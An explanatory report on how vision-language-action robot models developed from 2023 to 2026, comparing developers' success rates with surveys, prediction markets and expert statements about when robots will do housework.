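# How Robotics Forecasts Changed After Vision-Language-Action Models, 2023 to 2026

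## Generalist robot policies and the kinds of forecast made about robots

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind introduced the name in July 2023, and the start-up Physical Intelligence and the humanoid-robot maker Figure later released their own VLAs. A single VLA can fold a shirt, clear a table and bag groceries, which would earlier have required several separate programs.

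Over the same years, many AI researchers, users of forecasting sites and roboticists changed their estimates of when robots would do housework and other jobs that need manual skill. Whether they changed them by the right amount depends on whether one measures progress by task breadth or by deployment reliability. Task breadth is the number of different tasks a robot has done at least once. Deployment reliability is the share of attempts in ordinary use that succeed without human help. A new model can greatly increase task breadth while leaving reliability about the same, and a forecaster who watches only demonstration videos will have trouble telling whether reliability has improved.

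### One program per task

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The input is usually a few camera images and the robot's joint angles, and the output is a motor command. The robot runs the policy repeatedly, often many times a second, so that each command can correct for the effects of the last one.

On a factory line, the rule can be almost trivial. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the announcement of the company's first model, gives the example of an industrial robot that repeats the same weld in the same spot. Engineers work out the motion in advance and keep the surroundings fixed. This stops working once the objects vary. In February 2026, a partner of Physical Intelligence wrote on the company's site that conventional automation had failed at packing online orders because the items, the soft packaging and the workflow differ from one order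 to the next.

Machine learning removed the need to write robot motions by hand, but most trained systems could still do only one task. Researchers would record examples of one job on one robot in one room and train a network on them. Vuong and Sanketi (2023) wrote in *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, "Changing a single variable often requires starting from scratch."

The main cause was a shortage of data. Language models learn from text already on the web, but no comparable collection of recorded robot movements existed. Chebotar and Yu (2023) wrote in *RT-2* that a robot would have to gather first-hand experience of every object, environment, task and situation. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) compares some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one of Meta's language models with about a million episodes (full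 runs at a task) for the largest robot dataset it lists. The units differ, so the ratio means little, but the gap is enormous.

There were exceptions before 2023. RT-1, a small Google network from 2022, followed written instructions to pick up, open and place things in an office kitchen. Other groups added a language model to a conventional robot. The language model chose from a set of ready-made movements, and separate controllers carried them out. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) argued that these controllers gain nothing from what the language model has learned about the world, and had the language model produce the movements itself.

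### How a VLA turns an instruction into movement

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. Its developers train it without a robot, on web material such as captioned pictures and questions about pictures. Brohan and colleagues started from two existing Google models, in versions with 5 to 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) started from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, partly because a small network is easier to run at the speed a robot needs.

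The network is then trained on demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely as it does a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands, and each recording is labelled with what the robot was doing. Training adjusts the network until it outputs commands close to the person's when given the images and the label. The demonstrations for RT-2 came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, and added the public collection described in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which has over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

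A policy's performance depends heavily on how developers mix the training data. Brohan and colleagues found that policies generalised better when further training combined web data with robot recordings than when it used robot recordings alone. Black and colleagues trained in two passes, first on a broad set of recordings of mixed quality and then on a narrower set of carefully chosen examples. They reasoned that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a network trained only on them has no examples of how to recover from one, while a network trained only on poor demonstrations would learn to work slowly and clumsily.

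The web stage of training mostly adds knowledge of what things are. RT-2 could put an object on a particular number or pick the smallest item on a table, though no robot demonstration had covered either request. The movements were ordinary picking and placing, and Brohan and colleagues write that the model's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data. So a video of a robot obeying a surprising instruction is good evidence about recognition and language, but rather weak evidence about physical skill. That limit may be loosening. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports first signs of a model recombining trained skills to do new tasks.

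The last step is to get movements out of a network built to produce text, and here the two designs part ways.

RT-2 outputs robot movements as tokens, the same way it outputs text. Each command has eight parts: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for how far the gripper opens, and one that signals the end of the task. Brohan and colleagues divide the range of each continuous part into 256 equal bins and give each bin a token. If one command could move the hand up to 5 centimetres forward or back, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres. While the robot is working, the software restricts the network to these action tokens, so it cannot produce a sentence instead. The drawback is that RT-2 runs slowly. The 55-billion-parameter version ran on remote servers and produced one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion version produced about five.

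π0 outputs continuous numbers, 50 commands at a time, through a method called flow matching. Take a demonstrated block of 50 commands, $A$, and a block of random noise, $\epsilon$, and blend them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the blend together with the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and training rewards it for outputting the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, $A - \epsilon$. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own update rule.) To control a robot, the software starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in whatever direction $v$ the network gives for the current observation $o$:

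$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Starting from noise helps because many tasks have more than one right answer. A person may fold the left sleeve first or the right, and a network trained to output a single average movement could end up reaching between them. With flow matching, different starting noise leads to one fold or the other. A separate block of 300 million parameters, which the paper calls the action expert, does the flow matching. The whole model can issue up to 50 commands a second, which is fast enough for cloth that shifts while the robot is holding it. Physical Intelligence also released a token-based variant of π0 in February 2025, using a more efficient encoding.

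By 2025 developers were also pairing the VLA with a planning model. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a reasoning model that plans a task, estimates progress and can call a VLA to carry out the movements. A forecast about "a robot" is therefore usually about a machine and several pieces of software, and any of these can fail.

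### Releases, 2023 to 2026

- 28 July 2023: RT-2, Google DeepMind's model that writes movements as tokens.
- 3 October 2023: Open X-Embodiment, the pooled dataset, with models trained on it, from Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories.
- 31 October 2024: π0, Physical Intelligence's first generalist policy, meaning one control program for many tasks and several kinds of robot.
- 20 February 2025: Helix, which Figure's *Helix* presents as a VLA for a humanoid's whole upper body; the date comes from the trade outlet OFweek's *After Parting Ways with OpenAI, Figure AI Unveils Its "Secret Weapon"* (2025).
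- March 2025: Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's first VLA built on its Gemini models.
- 22 April 2025: π0.5, which Physical Intelligence aimed at unfamiliar homes and not at new skills.
- 25 September 2025: Gemini Robotics 1.5, dated here by its companion reasoning model.
- 17 November 2025: π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence trained further by reinforcement learning, that is, on the outcomes of practice.
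- 16 April 2026: π0.7, Physical Intelligence's model that also accepts pictures of the intended result.
- 30 July 2026: Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced for control of entire humanoids.
- 10 November 2026: Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called Google DeepMind's most capable VLA.

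Nine of these eleven came out in or after October 2024. Forecasters in 2023 could draw on RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment at most, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting any early change of opinion to VLAs in general.

### Four kinds of forecast

A survey aggregate summarises the answers many people gave to one question at about the same time, usually as a median. If the organisers repeat the question word for word and draw on the same population, a shift in the median is decent evidence that opinion in the field moved, but little evidence of why. Surveys tend to be a year or more apart, so several robot releases and advances in language models can fall between two of them, and most AI researchers do not build robots. The respondents also change between surveys, which can shift the median even if nobody changed their mind.

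The community prediction on Metaculus gives closer timing. The platform combines its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and updates the result continuously, so the prediction the day before a release can be compared with the prediction a week later. However, users are forecasting how a question will resolve under its written criteria. A fall may mean that robots disappointed people, or that users noticed a strict condition, such as one about the size of the kitchen. Users also choose whether to take part, and a striking video may attract people who were impressed by it.

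On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in an outcome with play money, and the price of a "yes" share can be read as a probability. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so prices can reflect news within hours. But in a thin market one determined trader can move the price a long way, and the prospect of a play-money profit in 2030 gives traders little reason to correct an error today. The person who wrote the question usually settles it as well, so the price also reflects traders' guesses about that person's judgement. The price on a fixed-deadline question should drift down while nothing happens, so a steady price can reflect growing optimism.

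Individual statements are forecasts in which a named person gives a date or a probability. They often include reasons, which the other kinds mostly lack, and the speaker may have first-hand experience with robots. They are also the hardest kind to compare over time, because people rarely answer the same question twice in the same words. Even identical wording can express a different forecast, since someone who says "five years away" in both 2025 and 2026 has moved the date from 2030 to 2031.

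In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, for the year when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine first offered "single-digit" years and said the date was hard to pin down. Patel proposed narrowing it by binary search, and Levine settled on five years as "a good median". The summary at the top of the interview gives this as 2030. Levine is well placed to make this estimate, but he also runs a company with a stake in the answer, and giving a single year implies more certainty than he expressed in the interview.

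### A demonstration, a product and a working household robot

Levine described three different events in the same interview, and forecasts often merge them. He said that Physical Intelligence could already get a robot to fold laundry, or to go into an unfamiliar home and try to clean the kitchen. He hoped that within one or two years some robot would be competent enough to do a job people wanted done, and would be doing it for real. The five-year median applied only to the housekeeper. Any of the three could be taken as the answer to "when will robots do housework?"

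A first demonstration needs only one success. The developer chooses the robot, the room and which take to show, and may have made many earlier attempts. The demonstration shows that the task is possible for that robot under those conditions, and it increases task breadth by one task.

Companies can start selling a robot well before or well after the technology is ready. They can sell a machine that does very little, or one that a remote worker steers through the difficult parts. They can also hold back a capable machine because of its price. Stanford University's review reports average selling prices for humanoids as high as $200,000 in 2024 and lists battery life and safety among the remaining barriers to household use. A company could still film a demonstration despite these obstacles.

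A robot that works reliably in ordinary homes has to meet conditions that the other two events do not require. It needs transfer, the ability to do a trained task with objects and rooms absent from the training data, because its developer will not have collected data in the buyer's home. When Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, it acknowledged that developers had been testing recent VLAs, including its own π0, in settings that closely matched their training. The robot also needs a low rate of interventions, when a person must step in because it has failed or got stuck. A robot that attempts 20 chores a day and succeeds at 95 percent of them still needs its owner's help about once a day, which may be too often for someone who bought it to be free of the chores or who cannot bend down to pick up what it dropped. Evidence that a robot meets these conditions takes months of ordinary use in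 many homes to collect, with a count of every failure and every time a remote operator took over.

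## What the robots were shown to do, and how reliably

Developers usually measure a robot by its success rate, the share of attempts that end as intended. The same robot's rate can vary widely with the time limit, how much a person tidies up between attempts and what counts as success. In most of the tests below, the robot's developer set all three. Few of the tests measure deployment reliability in the strict sense of unaided success in ordinary use.

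### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in 2023

Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials. They first gave it more than 200 instructions that its robot training data covered, such as picking up a can, knocking something over or opening a drawer. They varied the position of the objects and the robot, and the time of day. The two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91 and 93 percent of the time. RT-1, a much smaller 2022 network trained on the same robot recordings, succeeded 92 percent of the time.

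RT-2's advantage over RT-1 appeared on unfamiliar material. Brohan and colleagues changed the objects, the background or the room in more than 280 further tasks, mostly picking and placing. Both versions of RT-2 had an average success rate of 62 percent, compared with 32 percent for RT-1. The larger version scored 96 percent against the easier new backgrounds but only 35 percent at an office desk with monitors, which looked quite unlike the kitchen where the training data came from. The other version scored 33 percent at the desk. The team ran each instruction between one and five times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single instruction.

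Web training therefore roughly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar tasks but did not change it on familiar ones, which had little room to improve. Still, a robot that succeeds 92 percent of the time fails about one attempt in twelve, and these were tasks as simple as picking up a can.

RT-2 could follow some instructions that no robot demonstration had covered, such as moving a banana near the number equal to two plus one. The better version carried out 60 percent of these instructions, compared with 17 percent for RT-1. It did best with symbols (82 percent) and worse when it had to reason about the request (46 percent). Brohan and colleagues also reported that RT-2 did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, and precise movements such as folding a towel, all of which are common in housework.

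### Unfamiliar homes in 2025

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data (Black, Brown et al., 2025, *π0.5*). Wheeled robots with two arms put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. The team ran ten trials per task, and many tasks took two to five minutes. They reported that the robots succeeded consistently in every home.

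Their scores are percentages of points, though, with one point for each completed step. In the sink task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink. A robot that picks up all four but drops one on the floor scores seven out of eight, or 88 percent, although it has not finished the job. In the drawer task, a robot that leaves the drawer open loses a quarter of the points. The team also excluded trials it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. That is reasonable for comparing two models on the same hardware, but a household would count a broken-down robot as a failure.

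A second test measured whether the robot would pick the right object. In two unfamiliar kitchen scenes, it was told to move one of five objects to the drawer or the sink. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), gives a success rate of 83 percent for kinds of object in the training data and 94 percent for kinds not in it, such as a funnel or safety goggles. The higher figure probably does not mean that new objects are easier, because the two figures come from different sets of objects and only the 83 percent figure includes moves to the sink.

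The experiments on training data are more informative. Without web data, success with new kinds of object fell from 94 to 74 percent. Without recordings from stationary robots in many different homes, it fell to 31 percent. Black and colleagues also trained versions on household recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, and average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained in the test homes. For these few chores, unfamiliar homes were mostly no longer the obstacle, and the remaining failures must have had other causes.

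All of this evidence comes from one company's work. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, a July 2026 review, calls the home tests notable but points out that the developers chose the conditions and that nobody had independently reproduced the results.

### Practice on a single task

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence shifted its focus from getting robots to work in new settings to making them reliable. Its *π∗0.6* (2025), which announced this work, explains that a robot trained only on demonstrations can easily learn to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. This is because errors compound. For example, a gripper might close slightly off-centre and leave the object at an angle that no demonstration contained. The robot is then more likely to make a second, larger mistake, and so on until the attempt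 fails.

In the company's remedy, a method called Recap, the robot learns a task from demonstrations and then practices it many times. A remote operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Its estimates show which movements brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. The model trains on both these movements, marked as good, and the others, marked as bad. When the robot is working, the software prompts the model to produce good movements.

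The paper, also called *π∗0.6* (2025), sets out four main tests, each with a time limit:

- folding a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket and stacking it, in 200 seconds;
- folding a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of 11 kinds of clothing, in 500 seconds;
- making and serving a double espresso, in 200 seconds, without spilling coffee or dropping the filter holder;
- building a cardboard box, labelling it and putting it in a crate, in 600 seconds.

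Human raters judged the attempts. The final model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except the button-up shirt. On the shirt and espresso tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Most box assembly failures came from running out of time.

In the paper's narrowest test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, always starting from the same flat position. The team chose that position because the earlier version often failed from it. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, the highest figure in the paper. So practice can remove a known fault, at least when the garment and its starting position never change.

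Physical Intelligence also filmed longer runs. One robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, another folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Unlike short trials, long runs test whether a robot can keep working after its own mistakes. However, the company reports how much work the robots finished in these runs but not how many attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated. Training also took a good deal of human labour, as people reset the scene between practice attempts, judged the outcomes and made corrections. Each specialised model had been trained through practice on its own task.

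### Where household tasks stood in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They relied on published results and interviews with roboticists, and they considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They then put each task in one of five categories:

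- **Early research stage**: robots have done only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- **Significant limits in lab**: robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and the task is not close to real-world use.
- **Validated in lab**: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability.
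- **Pilot deployment**: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- **Production deployment**: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

None of the six household tasks reached the last two categories.

| Household task | Category | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples |
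| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spillage, water on leaves, no test with new plants |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could load the dishwasher, put things away and wipe surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | No commercial use on the full range of clothes |
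| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Frequent failures on the first try |

The industrial and navigation tasks varied more in how far they had developed. Furniture assembly was at the early research stage, while all three navigation tasks were in pilot or production use. One manipulation task, picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, was also in pilot or production use, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that its reliability exceeded 99 percent and might be as high as 99.9. A warehouse operator can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way, which is harder in a home, where people move furniture and buy new pans.

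Rivière and Denain name transfer to new tasks and settings as the main bottleneck. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed used robots that developers had fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers to assume no transfer unless a developer has shown it. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, largely because of Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes. Even in these tasks, robots may adapt more easily to a new building than to the same objects in a new state. Nobody had tested how a kitchen robot copes with dried food instead of fresh, or with a nearly full dishwasher. Rivière and Denain were less worried that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, since an owner who is out at work may not mind.

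The categories combine task breadth with reliability, which matters when using them to judge a forecast. Bedroom tidying counts as "validated in lab" because Physical Intelligence had shown every part of the job, with transfer, even though π0.5 often needed more than one try. Rivière and Denain argue that per-task reliability matters less in homes than range and robustness. They suggest that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90 percent reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. Their argument is plausible for laundry, where a failure means a crumpled shirt, but less so for cooking, where they note that errors can be unrecoverable and the worst can be dangerous.

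The most complete numbers are for laundry. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence had success rates of 95 percent on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. The robots folded simple items about five times slower than a person and jeans at least ten times slower. Rivière and Denain define basic laundry to exclude anything that needs unbuttoning first.

The start-up DYNA Robotics did better with simpler cloth. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with no human interventions, at roughly 60 percent of a person's speed. The success rate was 99.4 percent, or about five failures in the day. In a commercial deployment at Monster Laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. That figure isn't directly comparable to the napkin success rate, because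 a towel can pass the check even if somebody helped the robot fold it. Three months of paid work is still stronger evidence than any laboratory trial in this section, but the job was narrow, since towels, like napkins, are flat, uniform rectangles.

Other narrow tasks followed the same pattern. Figure's humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor belt for an hour of uncut video, with about 95 percent accuracy and at a quarter of an average worker's speed. Figure did not test it on other kinds of package. Google DeepMind trained a robot on 2,000 demonstrations of lacing a shoe and got 70 percent success. For a messier version of the task, it used 3,000 demonstrations and got 40 percent. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model for its attempts at the roboticist Benjie Holson's household challenges in December 2025.

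### Tests by outsiders

Independent testing of robots is rare, mainly because it is expensive. It requires hardware, a room and a person to put everything back after each attempt, whereas a language model can answer thousands of test questions overnight.

RoboArena spreads this work among volunteers, who run pairs of policies and compare them. The results feed into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an article in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, argues that tournaments suit robots because they need relatively few trials, and that tasks chosen by many different people are harder to train for in advance. But an Elo rating only measures how policies perform against each other. The top policy could still fail most of its attempts, so a forecaster can learn little from its rank about when a robot will be good enough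 for a home.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, says that teams that volunteered to assess policies often left some of their assigned evaluations unfinished. The newsletter treats this as a sign of benchmark hacking, which teams have an obvious reason to do once a good ranking is valuable.

Robots still fail roughly 88 percent of household tasks, according to a finding from Stanford's latest AI Index reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This often-repeated figure contrasts with the companies' results. The index itself, *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

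The 12 percent and 95 percent success rates measure different things. Physical Intelligence's 95 percent is for a robot folding two kinds of garment, a task that its developers had selected and trained for. The 12 percent is an average over household tasks, including many that no developer has concentrated on, and it depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and whether half-finished jobs get partial credit. The lower figure is a better guide to how a robot bought today would handle whatever its owner needed done, but a poor guide to how well robots can do a chore that a company has decided to work on.

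### New models from April to November 2026

π0.7, from April 2026, removed one of the costs of high reliability. The espresso, laundry and box-building results of the previous November had each needed a specialised model. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched the success rates of those specialists with a single model, and sometimes worked faster. Part of its training data came from the specialists' own practice, so this is best seen as collecting existing skills in one place. The reliability of each task stayed about the same while the number of tasks that one model could do at that level went up.

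The model also transferred a skill between robots, folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company's expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience, did about as well on their first attempts at folding with the same arms. The comparison is impressive, but the operators were working through an unfamiliar and clumsy machine, and anyone folding by hand would do far better.

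Entirely new tasks were harder. When Physical Intelligence told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company then trained the planning part of the model on the instructions from several coached attempts, and the robot could do the task by itself.

Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body, followed in July. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a robot using the model to walk to a table and pick up a watering can. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates from the company's own charts. Apptronik's Apollo humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts, from a table in 68.4 percent and from the floor in 45.7 percent. With a different, many-fingered hand,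 it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent, probably because lining up the thread takes more precision than turning a bulb that is already in place. It used a dustpan in 32 percent of attempts and tied a trash bag in 44 percent.

In February, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could close a trash bag. Five months later a robot could, but it failed more often than it succeeded. Two-armed robots with simple grippers were still more reliable at ordinary work than the humanoid with fingers, with a 74.2 percent success rate on general picking and placing. These rates are well below the 90 percent or more that Physical Intelligence had reported for its practised tasks, but the tests differ too much to show that one company was ahead.

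In November, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The result is more meaningful than a laboratory one because it came from a real factory. But the job involved a known set of parts in a place designed for repetition, so the result fits what Rivière and Denain found about controlled environments and is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in a kitchen.

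General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, a high rate for a model that is not primarily a robot controller. Simulation leaves out worn motors, slippery packaging and many other sources of failure, so the rate on a physical robot could be lower.

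Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI models can do, found that language models handled objects far better when they worked through a VLA than when they controlled the arm themselves. The VLA did slightly better alone than with a language model supervising it, although the best supervisors came close to matching its results. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. This suggests that better language models will expand the range of tasks robots attempt sooner than they will correct poor grasps.

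### Paying customers, remote helpers and private homes

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models at customers' sites. Weave, which builds robots for the home, had a robot folding clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra had robots packing online orders in warehouses. Both companies employ people who step in remotely when a robot has trouble.

Weave measures autonomy as a percentage of total working time. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a short news item, reports a figure of 92 percent and attributes it to Sergey Levine. At that rate, the robot would need help for about five minutes in every hour. Ultra reported 96.4 percent autonomy over a full shift, and RoboHorizon gives its speed as 165 items an hour. Neither percentage is a success rate, because a robot can work alone for most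 of an hour and still need help with many garments if each intervention is short.

At both sites, Physical Intelligence's partners reported that each new model brought more autonomy or fewer failures. They also said that including Weave's own recordings in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry. These companies have a commercial interest in the results, but the figures cover interventions during real work, which most laboratory papers do not report.

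The laundromat gets the same stack of folded shirts whether the robot folded all of them or a specialist took over for the difficult ones, so a forecaster needs the intervention count to know which happened. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

There is least evidence about robots in private homes. 1X offers its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 or $500 a month, and Rivière and Denain judged that its plant-watering demonstration did not appear autonomous. Another company, Sunday, claimed that its robot could handle cutlery in unfamiliar houses while it was still in early testing. Physical Intelligence's home tests took place during visits by a research team. None of the success rates in this section comes from a robot that a household bought and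 used day to day, so we don't know how much teleoperation is used in such homes or how many chores the robots complete successfully without it.

The table collects the main results. Developers or their business partners measured all of them except the two labelled as outside assessments.

| Date | Task | Success rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Simple picking, placing and drawer tasks (RT-2) | 91–93% | Familiar instructions, varied positions |
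| July 2023 | Mostly picking and placing (RT-2) | 62% | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms |
| April 2025 | Moving a requested object (π0.5) | 83% for familiar kinds, 94% for new kinds | Kitchens absent from training |
| November 2025 | Espresso, boxes, T-shirts and shorts (π∗0.6) | Over 90% | Separate practice on each task |
| November 2025 | Folding one T-shirt (π∗0.6) | 97% | Same starting position every time |
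| By February 2026 | Folding laundry (Physical Intelligence) | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items | Developer's tests |
| By February 2026 | Folding napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | 24-hour run, no interventions |
| By February 2026 | Folding towels (DYNA) | 99% passed quality check | Three months of commercial work |
| By February 2026 | Sorting packages (Figure) | About 95% | One-hour demonstration |
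| February 2026 | Folding laundry (Weave, π0.6) | 92% of time autonomous | Laundromat, with remote help |
| February 2026 | Packing orders (Ultra, π0.6) | 96.4% autonomy | Warehouse shift, with remote help |
| April 2026 | Folding T-shirts (π0.7) | 80% | Robot with no folding data |
| April 2026 | Household tasks in general | About 12% | Outside assessment, AI Index |
| July 2026 | Picking up objects (Gemini Robotics 2) | 45.7% from floor, 76.3% from shelf | Humanoid, developer's tests |
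| July 2026 | Tying a trash bag (Gemini Robotics 2) | 44% | Humanoid, developer's tests |
| November 2026 | Picking and packing car parts (Google DeepMind) | 96% | Mercedes-Benz lines, proof of concept |
| November 2026 | Ten humanoid tasks (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 61% | Outside assessment, in simulation |

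## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked published machine learning researchers when AI will be able to do various tasks. Most of the tasks in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI involve language, games or mathematics, but a few are physical. Three of these appeared with the same wording in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the answers show how opinion changed between the year before RT-2 and the autumn after it.

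### Who answers, and what "feasible" means

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015 to take a survey. They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two rounds. In the summer of 2022, 738 authors from the same two conferences took part. In October 2023 the team added four publication venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got replies from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those it reached. The invitations kept the topic vague so that people with strong views about AI would not be more likely than others to reply.

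Each respondent estimates when four tasks will be feasible. The tasks are drawn at random from a list of 32 in the earlier rounds and 39 in 2023. A task counts as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could get it done within a year if it chose to. The robot doesn't have to exist yet, and it could be very expensive or useless for anything else.

The definition also sets no success rate, so one respondent might imagine a single good demonstration and another a robot that works all day without help. The survey is therefore a better guide to the range of tasks respondents expect robots to do than to how reliably they expect robots to work in deployment, although some task descriptions include strict conditions.

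| Task | Wording | 2016 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold clothes "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Within 10 years |
| LEGO | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", on non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years (late 2024) | Within 10 years |
| Race | "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years (spring 2028) | Within 10 years |
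| House wiring | "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", from a one-sentence request plus whatever information a person would get, with no further human input | Not asked | 17 years (about 2040) |

Each estimate is the point at which the respondents as a group gave the task a 50 percent chance of being feasible. For the first three tasks, Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates on a chart but do not print the years. The 17-year figure for wiring comes from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Of the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away, wiring was the only physical one. It is also the only one of the four tasks here whose description rules out human help, so it comes closest to testing unaided work.

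The 2016 estimate for laundry was much too early. By February 2026 the best robots still folded simple clothes about five times slower than a person. Several well-funded companies had been working on this task for years, so it is unlikely that a laboratory could have done better but had not tried.

In 2016, respondents expected AI to do laundry four years before it could write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. By 2023, they expected the essay first, and laundry had dropped to about 24th of the 39 tasks in order of expected date.

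### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks respondents when a task will be feasible in one of two ways. Half get the fixed-probabilities version and estimate how many years it will take for the task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The others get the fixed-years version and estimate the probability that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a time, $t_j$, and a probability, $p_j$.

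Three points do not make a full forecast, so the team fits a smooth curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100 percent, some early and some late. For respondent $i$, the software picks the curve $F_i$ that comes closest to the three points:

$$\min_{F_i} \sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(F_i(t_j)-p_j\right)^2$$

It then averages the curves of all $N$ respondents, and the group's estimate is the time at which the average reaches 50 percent:

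$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t), \qquad F(t^*)=0.5$$

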